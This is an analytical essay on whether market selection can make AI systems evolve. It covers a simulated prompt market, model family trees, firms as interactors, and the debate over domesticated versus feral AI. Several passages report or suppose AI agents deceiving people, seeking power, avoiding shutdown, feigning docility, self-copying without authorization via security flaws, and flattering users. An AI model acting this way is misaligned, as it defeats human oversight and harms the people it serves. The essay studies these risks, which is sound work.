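*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection among prompts can change the behavior of AI agents that know nothing about the selection. Each market had twenty agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer.

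Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one kind of market, the experimenters fined it 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they charged it one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote, with no fine for wrong answers. An agent whose balance fell below zero was bankrupt, and the experimenters' program removed it. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent started with the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units.

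At the beginning, the average agent was losing enough money in both markets to go bankrupt in the fifth round. Where errors cost money, it got 37 percent of its answers right and lost about 215 units a round. Where tokens cost money, it used about 309 tokens per answer and lost about 209 units a round.

The team also ran a neutral condition, with no payments or bankruptcies. In each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and passed on their features, but none had an advantage. The team ran each condition ten times, and the table gives the averages.

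| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end | Final share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but with only ten runs they could still be real. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without selection, perhaps because Sonnet tends to make a prompt more elaborate when it rewrites it. In the Price equation, this would be a transmission effect. Where errors cost money, such an effect would raise accuracy, as selection does, so selection may not account for the whole rise from 37 to 94 percent. The final accuracy was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition.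 The final token count was not, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute its increase to selection.

The market that charged for tokens gives clearer evidence, because selection there worked against any such tendency. Answer length fell and accuracy collapsed, both to significantly below their levels in the neutral condition. The family trees are consistent with strong selection. In eight of the ten runs, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

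Accuracy fell in that market, although it had no price there, because a model that writes out its working uses more tokens and also gets more answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. Where errors cost money, late prompts contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". Where tokens cost money, one instruction was "Silence is mandatory".

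The agents had no memory between rounds, received no feedback and had no information about the rules, including that they could go bankrupt. Sonnet had no information about the rules either when it rewrote the prompts. The agents' only tool was for submitting an answer, so none of them could have copied itself. Each call was a bounded service in Drexler's sense, yet the population changed within 25 rounds.

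The experiment is much weaker evidence about how common such selection is outside the laboratory. The team designed the copying rule and used a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. They compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm, a program that searches for good solutions by copying and varying the best ones so far. They also say the design roughly captures what people do when they try prompts, drop the failures and copy the successes. The team tested one model on simple arithmetic, and the agents did not trade or communicate.

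Customers also rarely pay full price for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor agents to do worse where someone checks the work, but point out that in some fields people can't or don't check it. Translation can be one of those fields, since a law firm where no one reads Portuguese will not notice a missing clause.

The experiment's most important limitation for premise 2 is that the number of agents stayed at twenty throughout. Even in the last round where tokens cost money, the average agent spent about 160 units to earn 100, so the population could last only because the experimenters kept giving new agents 1,000 units. The experiment therefore shows selection without a drive to reproduce, but it was not designed to show a population growing to a limit.

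### When the copier stops

The best defence of premise 2 is that without a drive to reproduce, copying stops as soon as the outside copier stops. The viral RNA would not have kept spreading if the experimenters had stopped supplying the enzyme. A farmer can get rid of wheat by not sowing it, but has to fight rats because they go on breeding. Boudry makes the same point when he remarks that an AI system will sit idle if nobody asks it anything. He also accepts that breeding under human control meets Lewontin's conditions, so he can agree with everything the Price equation implies about selection and still think that AI is much easier to stop because it lacks a drive.

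This difference between services and animals counts in favour of services, but it concerns how easily people could end the growth, while premise 2 is about why growth happens. A population with no drive to reproduce can grow for as long as whatever copies it keeps working. That can be a very long time. Viruses, for example, depend completely on cells to copy them and have never run out of cells. The company that sells translations will likewise keep adding copies for as long as they are profitable.

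A defender of premise 2 could reply that a drive is present, because the owner wants money. That would make the premise easier to believe, but the argument would fail, because its conclusion that services do not fuel Malthusian growth depends on the services themselves having no drives.

Stopping the copier also doesn't undo past selection. If the company behind the upselling wrapper stopped distributing it after ten quarters, its installations would level off but still make up about 86 percent of the market. That share would fall only if customers removed the wrapper or installed more of its rival. By stopping, the company would also give up a product that grows by 20 percent a quarter.

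## What gets copied in the AI market: models, prompts, wrappers, products and firms

The claim that markets select among AI systems is vague until it names a unit of selection. A company can lose money while its product gains users, and rivals can copy its sales pitch without ever seeing its code. Stated precisely, the objection to the no-drive argument grants that services have no drive to reproduce, but holds that the models behind them, and the prompts, agent wrappers, products and firms around them, still meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection: variation, inheritance and differences in rate of copying.

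| Unit | What varies | How a copy inherits it | Who copies it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Parameters, and with them skills and style | Exact copy of a file, or further training that starts from it | AI companies, outside developers | The supplier withdraws it, or users move to another model |
| Prompt | Wording | Pasted text, often with edits | Developers, sometimes a language model | Someone deletes or rewrites it |
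| Agent wrapper | Instructions, memory, tools, loop | Copied code | Developers, customers who install it | Users uninstall it, or the model it needs disappears |
| Product | Features, price, brand | New versions, imitations | Its company, rivals | Customers leave, or the company drops it |
| Firm | Ways of working, staff, contracts | New branches, imitation, staff who change jobs | Managers, rivals, consultants | Bankruptcy or closure |

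Variation is easy to find among models, prompts, wrappers, products and firms. Inheritance is nearly perfect for weights and code and much less reliable for firms. It is hardest to show that a variant's traits cause it to be copied more often, since a variant can also become common by luck.

### Family trees of models

The best-measured lineages belong to open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. Many entries list a parent, the existing model they were built from. Developers usually either fine-tune the parent (train it further on new examples) or quantize it (store its parameters less precisely to save memory). IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants across five generations. Of its 18 children, five were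 fine-tuned and the rest were quantized. Only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

Laufer and colleagues compared related models using the labels and documentation that developers attach to them. Members of one family were more alike than models picked at random. A child model's licence differed from its parent's in 15 percent of about 320,000 cases, and its listed task differed in 23 percent. But two children of the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, so developers must be changing models in similar directions. Children tend to list fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their documentation is about half as long as the parent's. Licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive, in some cases apparently against the terms of the parent's licence.

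Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure from the market or from developers' habits explains these trends, but that pressure need not be selection. If most people who fine-tune a multilingual model keep only its English, English-only models will become common even if they have no more descendants than other models. In the Price equation, that is a transmission effect. Showing selection would require evidence that models with a certain trait have more children because of it, whereas these trends come from comparing children with their parents. The family trees are good evidence of variation and inheritance, at least in what developers report about their models, but they don't show how much selection is occurring.

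The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Populations that run out of food follow a similar curve, and so do new technologies once most of the people who want them have them, so the levelling off is not evidence of a Malthusian limit.

When a company keeps a model's weights private, only that company can copy the model or build new versions from its weights. Customers affect the number of running instances only through what they buy.

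### Prompts and wrappers

Prompts spread mostly by copy and paste. Programmers who use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, can give the assistant standing instructions in files called Cursor rules. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reports that many of these rules appeared to be copied from similar projects or public collections of templates. One copied rule reads "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication". Some developers took a whole set of rules and added to it. JavaScript programmers often combined pieces from several sources, so a prompt, unlike most of the models in Laufer's trees, can have more than one parent.

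Such files are now common. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes a search of 8,370 public software projects for the instruction files of three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. The search found 2,303 files in 1,925 projects, nearly a quarter of those searched. According to *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), earlier research found that developers revise these files often, so copies soon begin to differ.

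It is less clear that better prompts get copied more. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* also describes a test of whether instruction files help coding agents complete their tasks. Files generated by a program brought no improvement, and files written by people brought only a marginal one. If the differences are that small, a developer can hardly tell a good file from a mediocre one, and a rule may spread just because it is in a popular template. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, by contrast, a program read each agent's exact profit before deciding which prompts to copy. That experiment is more like an owner tracking what each prompt earns than a programmer borrowing a file.

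An agent wrapper is copied whole when a customer installs it or a programmer starts a new project from its code. Its owner can also see whether it wins orders, so commercial wrappers probably meet Lewontin's conditions better than standalone prompts do. Copies of a product are harder to count, because a new version of the translation company's product isn't quite the offspring of the old one, and a rival that imitates the most popular feature copies only part of the design. It is simpler to treat the features as what gets copied and the product as what delivers them to the customer.

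### Firms that survive without trying to maximise profit

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that firms can't know in advance which decision will bring the most profit, but that the market still selects the profitable ones, because firms that lose money disappear whatever their owners intended. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer could mistake their luck for foresight.

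He applies this to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm uses less labour than the average firm did before. Likewise, if computing became more expensive, companies whose wrappers made fewer model calls would make up more of the market, even if nobody rewrote a wrapper.

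Alchian treats imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as their markups or advertising policies. They copy imperfectly, and sometimes a mistake turns out to be an improvement that other firms then copy.

To survive, a firm needs only a positive profit, which means doing better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race that someone wins even if all the runners loaf. Long survival can also be luck. In an example he borrows from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, a company may have lasted a century for reasons unrelated to its habits.

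The economist Milton Friedman later made a stronger claim, that natural selection justifies treating firms as if they maximised profit. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing this claim in his doctoral dissertation with simple models of an evolving industry and finding that the result depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Alchian's weaker claim is enough for the objection about AI, which requires only that some ways of doing business become more common than others.

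### Routines, and what happens when a firm fails

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) developed this approach into simulation models of whole industries and likened a firm's routines to genes. A routine is a group's settled way of working together, the counterpart of an individual's habit. In the translation company, one routine might determine who checks the legal terms before a contract goes back to the client. The company still has this routine at the weekend, when nobody is working, because the staff can resume it on Monday.

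The philosopher of biology David Hull distinguished replicators, which are copied, from interactors, which deal with their surroundings as cohesive wholes and thereby affect which replicators get copied. A rabbit's genes are replicators, and they deal with the environment only through the rabbit, which is an interactor. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) argues that firms are likewise interactors and their routines are replicators.

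They propose a test of whether something is an interactor. Let p(i, j) be the probability that i will cease to exist if j does, and let ε be a small positive number. A firm w has to meet four conditions:

- p(r, w) ≥ 1 − ε for every routine r that belongs to the firm. If the firm fails, its routines almost certainly disappear.
- Each routine is part of the firm's structure and interacts with the outside world through the firm.
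- p(x, w) < ε and p(w, x) < ε for every replicator or interactor x outside the firm, so that neither depends on the other for survival.
- The firm's properties determine how many successors its routines can be expected to have.

Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that firms pass the test. A routine consists of interlocking habits, which stop working together when the staff disperse. A firm's routines rarely survive intact even when another company buys it. But an employee's personal habits do not count as components of the firm, because the employee takes them to the next job.

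A prompt can outlast the firm that uses it, which makes it more like a personal habit than an organizational routine. Suppose the company behind the upselling wrapper spends too much on advertising and goes bankrupt. Its engineers find other jobs and remember which sales pitch worked, and rivals have already copied the wording. A year later the company (the interactor) is gone, but its pitch (one of the replicators it carried) is running in twenty other products. Bankruptcy therefore removes fewer traits from an AI market than from one where know-how exists only in the way a group of people works together.

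Such a company may also fail the independence condition. If its wrapper works with only one supplier's model, and the supplier withdraws that model, the company may have to close. Such a firm is less cohesive than the units Hodgson and Knudsen had in mind, and a count of surviving firms would be a poor guide to which prompts and code are spreading.

### Poor copies and deliberate changes

As Hodgson and Knudsen acknowledge, routines are much less durable than genes and firms copy them much less faithfully, which weakens the comparison between the two. An outsider can see what a successful firm does but not the unwritten understandings behind it, so transferring a routine successfully usually involves personal advice and contact as well as written instructions.

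*Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* (2006), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, goes further and suggests that the theory may not need any counterpart to genes. On this view, it is enough that firms adjust slowly, because the market then has time to reward some and punish others before they all become like the best firm.

This is a reasonable account of selection among firms, but it doesn't describe reproduction. George Price used the term "subset selection" for selection that only picks out part of an existing set, as a shopper picks apples from a stall. Alchian's travellers are an example, since the lack of petrol stops most of them and creates no new ones. Subset selection can change what the average firm is like, but because it only removes members, the population can grow only if the surviving firms expand or someone founds new firms like them.

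Firms also change on purpose. A manager who sees that a rival's routine works better can try to adopt it before the firm loses business. Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be random, so design and selection can operate together. But if firms redesign themselves faster than competition changes which firms survive and grow, most of the change in an industry will come from redesign.

### How strongly markets select among firms

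Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, measured the two effects in about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. They divided the change in an industry's average productivity into two parts:

ΔΠ = Σ s̄ᵢ Δπᵢ + Σ π̄ᵢ Δsᵢ

Here Π is the industry's productivity, πᵢ is output per worker at firm i, and sᵢ is the firm's share of the industry's workers. Δ is the change from one year to the next, and a bar marks the average of the two years. The left sum is the improvement within firms, and the right sum is the effect of workers moving between firms, which economists often use as a measure of selection.

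Suppose two translation companies each employ half the workers in their industry. One translates 100 pages per worker per day and the other 80, so the average is 90. If the more productive company's share of the workers rises to 60 percent, the average rises to 92, and the gain comes entirely from the change in shares. The average also rises to 92 if the shares stay equal and each company learns to translate two more pages per worker per day, but then the gain comes entirely from improvement within the companies.

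In the real data, learning within firms accounted for nearly all of the productivity growth. In the median industry, movement between firms contributed 10 percent of it in France, 9 percent in the United States and 6 percent in Britain, while in Germany the contribution was slightly negative. Dosi and colleagues also found that productivity accounted for between 14 and 19 percent of the variation in firms' sales growth in the median industry of each country. Nearly all of that came from recent changes in productivity, and being consistently more productive than other firms had almost no effect. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

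Dosi and colleagues could not tell firms that had closed from firms whose records were missing, so their figures describe selection among survivors and leave out failure, the most drastic form of selection. Studies they review found that about half of new firms fail within five years. That rate is high, but selection among firms is still slower than selection among prompts when an owner compares ten of them every week.

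Output per worker may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) examined industries where prices and physical quantities could be observed separately. A company that produces 12 pages per dollar of cost and sells them at $1.00 each earns $12 in revenue, while a rival that produces 10 and charges $1.30 earns $13. The rival looks more productive by revenue although it is physically less efficient. The paper found that physically efficient producers tended to charge lower prices, so studies that measured productivity by revenue had mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and understated both. Dosi and colleagues used value added per worker, which has the same problem, so selection may be stronger than their figures suggest. The market rewards profitability, which can come from translating efficiently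 or from having customers who will pay more.

Even profitability may not lead to growth. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), a study of Italian and French industrial firms by Angelo Secchi and colleagues, found that more efficient firms stayed more profitable for years, but that productivity and profitability were at most weakly related to growth. The owners of a profitable firm can take the profits out, and the firm's share of the industry the next year is then no larger than an unprofitable rival's.

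These results count against any argument that assumes the best AI company will take over its market, but less against selection among prompts and wrappers. A manufacturer needs machines and trained staff before it can grow, while a software company can start more instances the same day and discard a prompt with almost no loss. Markets could therefore select strongly among the things AI firms copy, even if they select only weakly among the firms themselves. Data on how quickly customers abandon AI products, and why, would test this better than factory records.

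### Could a firm and its AI reproduce together?

So far, firms have looked like poor reproducers that carry very good replicators. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) considers how this might change. Several times in the history of life, things that reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Single cells gave rise to animals, and two kinds of microbe merged into the ancestor of all complex cells. Biologists usually study cases in which independent lineages join. Rainey asks whether a lineage could also make something and then absorb it into its own reproduction, which he calls an autogenic transition.

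Most things that lineages make do not become part of a new unit in this way. Tools and language have changed human evolution but still depend on the people who use them. At the other extreme, a few cancers have escaped the bodies that produced them. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils pass from one animal to another and have evolved as a separate lineage for many generations. Rainey argues that people may overlook a transition involving AI because a component that starts out as a tool continues to look like one.

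He describes three routes by which humans and AI might come to evolve together:

- AI systems persist and improve through retraining but do not reproduce. They change the conditions under which people succeed, and people remain the ones who reproduce. Rainey thinks current large language models broadly fit this description.
- AI systems form lineages that copy themselves and evolve, and these become partners of human lineages, as the two microbes did.
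- Children inherit AI systems derived from those their parents used, under some stable social rule, so that each family's combination of people and AI has descendants.

The routes through replicating AI lineages and inherited AI require the composite of humans and AI to reproduce. The route through persistent AI systems does not, so it does not produce a new evolving unit, although it can still change which people and organisations do well. The open models on Hugging Face fit this last route imperfectly because they have branching lines of descent, even though people make every copy.

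Rainey writes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If a company's routines, training methods and decision rules were encoded in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit people to work with it. The new organisation would resemble its parent much more closely than an ordinary imitation does. Competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produce others like themselves, and companies would probably choose and keep employees according to how well they complied with the system. Rainey adds that humans would not be guaranteed to stay in charge. When two microbes merged to form the first complex cells, one became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes.

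He calls the analysis speculative, and it is in tension with Hodgson and Knudsen's test. Encoding routines in software makes them easier to copy faithfully, which would help a firm reproduce. But it also makes it easier for the routines to leave the firm and outlive it, which would make the firm less of a unit. The outcome depends on whether the routines are copied together. If the owner of the translation company copies its whole system, from pricing rules to staff training, and opens a second company in São Paulo, the first company has, in a sense, reproduced. If rivals copy only its sales prompt, the prompt has reproduced but the company hasn't.

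## Human control over copying: domestication and wild evolution

A person decides to make the copy, whether the owner opens a second company in São Paulo or a rival borrows the sales prompt. Evolution is domestication when people decide which variants to copy, as they do with cattle and wheat. In wild evolution no one controls the copying, and fitness is success at persisting and spreading. Selection among AI systems could therefore meet Lewontin's conditions and still be harmless, if people control it as farmers control the breeding of a herd. Most of the researchers who debate this worry that AI systems will evolve to be selfish and take power from humans, which is a different danger from Malthusian growth. But they disagree mainly about who controls the copying, and that matters for both dangers.

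### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that human control will not hold. He tells the argument as a story, which he calls hypothetical and speculative:

1. AI agents become cheaper and more reliable than human workers. Companies and governments that delegate more work to them beat those that hold back.
2. Months go by in which nobody needs to correct an agent, so managers drop the checks to save money. They begin to set vague, open-ended goals, and they give agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.
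3. Users adapt their agents to different jobs and set different limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught.
4. Agents with looser limits generally do better because they have more options. Deceiving people, seeking power and avoiding shutdown also help agents reach their goals.
5. Companies with less capable agents copy the more capable ones, and these traits spread.
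6. AI agents begin to design their own successors, and many generations pass within minutes. The intentions of the original developers soon stop mattering.

The argument rests on two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. In 2024 lecture slides with the same title, Hendrycks divides selfishness into egoism (favouring oneself) and nepotism (favouring one's kin). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) supports the first premise by applying Lewontin's three conditions to AI development, where many developers make many different systems and competition determines which features become common. For the second, it gives examples from biology, such as lions that kill cubs and viruses whose new surface proteins get past a host's defences.

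The argument that selection favors looser limits assumes that they earn the owner more money. Suppose that two versions of the program that sells translated manuals differ only in their limits. The strict version sells a translation only if the publisher has agreed, and earns $700 a week. The loose version also sells pirated translations when it predicts that no one will notice, and earns $1,000. An owner who copies whichever version earns more will copy the loose version, perhaps without finding out why it did better. But if the loose version has a 5 percent chance each week of a $10,000 fine, the fines cost an average of $500 a week, which leaves $500, less than the strict version earns. Looser limits are therefore an advantage only if they bring in more than they cost, which here depends on how well someone enforces the law.

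### Two senses of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich, in their 2025 reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His premise that selection will act on AI needs only Lewontin's minimal definition, which dog breeding also satisfies, but his premise that selection produces selfishness is plausible only for blind selection, in which no one chooses the survivors. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but argue that it greatly affects which traits evolve. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, killing dogs that bit them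 or preventing those dogs from breeding.

They describe the difference more exactly using Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, an abstract space in which each dimension measures one way a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. The dimensions include how accurately members are copied and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply without varying. Empires are also marginal, because they grow at different rates but have no clear births.

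AI systems differ from the textbook case of evolution in how they vary and how they inherit traits. Organisms vary mainly through small random errors. Cells with nuclei make at most about one uncorrected mistake for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy. Software copies are usually exact, so new variants may come mostly from engineers, who can redesign a whole system at once. AI developers also borrow from one another, as Drexler described, which mixes lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens when this happens, but bacteria are a counterexample, since they pass genes to unrelated neighbours and antibiotic resistance spreads faster as a result.

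Boudry and Friederich consider it most important whether selection is blind or deliberate. Even if variation is random, whoever picks the survivors determines what evolves. They therefore use the criterion that biologists most often apply to animals, control of reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which members breed, and goes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion, because most choose their own mates. In their view, AI systems were fully domesticated, since people decided which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

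*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the same side and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI the opposite of selfish. It predicts that AI systems will flatter their users, and warns that people with unrealistic beliefs could become more extreme when an AI keeps agreeing with them.

Domestication does not guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich point out. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. AI systems count as domesticated if people control their reproduction, whatever traits those people select for. In the example of the pirated manuals, the owner is a breeder in every sense, but selects only for income.

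Boudry and Friederich consider whether competition could push developers to breed dangerous systems that none of them wants. They reply that flying and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers and lawsuits. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and engineers understand its inner workings less well, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness.

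The reply refutes the inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. It is less reassuring about any particular market, because Boudry and Friederich say that nobody can predict which pressures will shape future systems. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without human control and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably evolve to preserve themselves, seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to print copies of themselves.

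They add the qualification that superintelligent systems that escaped human control might plan their own evolution, which would then not be blind. Such planning seems to make design deliberate without removing selection. In Harris's model, programs design their successors deliberately, but lineages still gain or lose computing power according to how well those successors do.

### The exchange in PNAS

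In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask when AI systems could begin to undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two kinds of scenario. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment that no one controls. Boudry observes that this is almost the same as the distinction between domestication and going feral in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of the essay on multiplying brooms.

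One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. No one defines what counts as success. According to Boudry, Tierra has produced parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races, all safely inside a closed computer system.

Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving towards an ecosystem. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of AI agents that write code. It picks an agent, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version before deciding whether to keep it. Boudry replies that people chose the coding benchmarks it uses as tests, so the machine is a breeding programme. He is right about the machine as designed. But if someone replaced the benchmarks with income from customers, the loop would favour whatever customers paid for, and the designer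 would no longer set the criteria.

One objection that Müller and colleagues raise to the comparison with domestic animals is that it assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model or a shared agent template, so users, hobbyists and competitors all take part in selection. They say this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always lacked central control. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs through their separate decisions, often without thinking about it. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish.

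The answer works well for hobbyists, who may want very different things, but less well for businesses. Companies with very different customers may all keep whichever version of their software earns most. If a trait raises income almost everywhere, having many breeders will not stop it from spreading.

Boudry responds to their objection that platforms, attackers and markets can undo a developer's selection for docility with the example of cigarettes. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. The harm was real, but it came from people who wanted profits, and he thinks calling the cigarettes selfish only causes confusion. The example supports his point that the purposes lie with people rather than the product. It also shows that a product can spread widely and do great harm while its makers keep complete control of its production.

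Müller and colleagues also object that breeders have selected animals and crops for superficial traits, such as the colour of fur or the taste of milk, which do not help them outwit people. People will select AI, they argue, for cognitive ability, which is what allows humans to control other species. Boudry replies that programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability, and that these programs now play far better than any human without having become harder to control.

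A chess program can only output moves, however good it becomes. A translation service is similar, since a better translator still returns a text and stops. But an autonomous agent with a browser and a payment account can use extra ability in ways its owner did not foresee.

Boudry condensed his answers into a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in July. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they concentrate on what breeders can observe. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a fault appears once in a million runs, a developer who tests 10,000 runs has about a 99 percent chance of never seeing it. A service that runs ten million times a day would produce the fault about ten times a day.

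In his July essay, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says it was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. In their paper, Boudry and Friederich mention a less reassuring precedent, in which potato breeders reactivated dormant genes and produced poisonous varieties. Unlike puppies in a litter, which differ genetically, copies of a model are identical, so a company that installs one on a thousand servers installs any hidden fault on all of them.

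Boudry and Friederich argued that an AI system that understands how people select it and pretends to be docile would already have to be selfish, so this scenario could not explain where selfishness comes from. They added that for deception to evolve, deceptive systems would have to do better over many generations without provoking designers to select against them. Müller and colleagues respond that the origin of deception doesn't matter, because deception that comes from training can still give a system leverage over people. The system could use that leverage to gain the ability to copy itself with variation, and wild evolution could start from there.

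This is a better argument than the claim that market competition has already made AI selfish, because it requires only one escape from human control. Müller and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that escape is feasible. One reports that AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and the other that models copied themselves without authorization by exploiting security flaws in host computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, and the papers, as they describe them, do not show copies that compete and pass on useful differences. But if AI systems can already copy themselves, keeping them domesticated takes human vigilance, unlike with wheat, which cannot escape.

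### Precaution and the chance of going feral

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They want governments to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

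Boudry objects that the precautionary principle covers the risks of a technology but not what people lose by going without it. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged air pollution from fossil fuels, and for delays to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused many more clots than the vaccine. He takes a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks more seriously, but doubts that expertise in machine learning is enough to judge whether such a risk exists. The Rio Declaration already limits the principle to cost-effective measures, so his objection applies more to the demand to plan for the worst case than to the declaration.

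The two sides are closer on what would happen after an escape. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to destroy self-copying AI would favour the copies best at evading them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that such systems would be very hard to eradicate, and thinks someone will probably release them sooner or later, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. He is reassured that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

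A reader of his essay added that AI could go feral but never be wild like a wolf, since it would start with traits people had selected. Feral dogs are more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them.

These are stronger reasons to doubt that feral AI would end humanity than to doubt that it would multiply until it reached a limit. A parasite that leaves its hosts alive may still be as numerous as they can support. Of all the cases in this debate, a feral population competing for computing time most closely resembles the case Malthus described.

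### Harm without selfishness

In a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, Ramsey and Tao deny that selfishness is the source of the danger. If they are right, a proof that AI will stay unselfish would do much less to rule out that danger than Hendrycks and his critics suppose.

The word "selfish" has two meanings here. In ordinary speech, a selfish person puts their own interests first. Boudry and Friederich use the word this way for an AI system that understands its own situation and unconditionally wants to go on existing. Biologists also call genes selfish as a metaphor, because the genes that persist are those whose effects help them spread. In this sense, one could say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving the dog floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich find such talk misleading when a person chooses which traits to breed, since the breeder's taste explains the ears.

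Harm requires neither kind of selfishness. *AI and Evolution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares humanity's possible future with the position of gorillas today. Most people don't want to harm gorillas, but human projects conflict with what gorillas need, and the species may die out. Boudry's cigarettes and the army's obedient weapons also do harm without putting their own interests first. Malthusian growth requires neither selfishness nor a drive to reproduce.

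### Domesticated services in a market no one breeds

A bounded translation service is about as domesticated as software can be. Its developer chooses the training data and the tests, decides when to release a new version and can withdraw the old one. The service cannot copy itself. Boudry and Friederich have the better argument about whether such a service will evolve a wish to dominate people.

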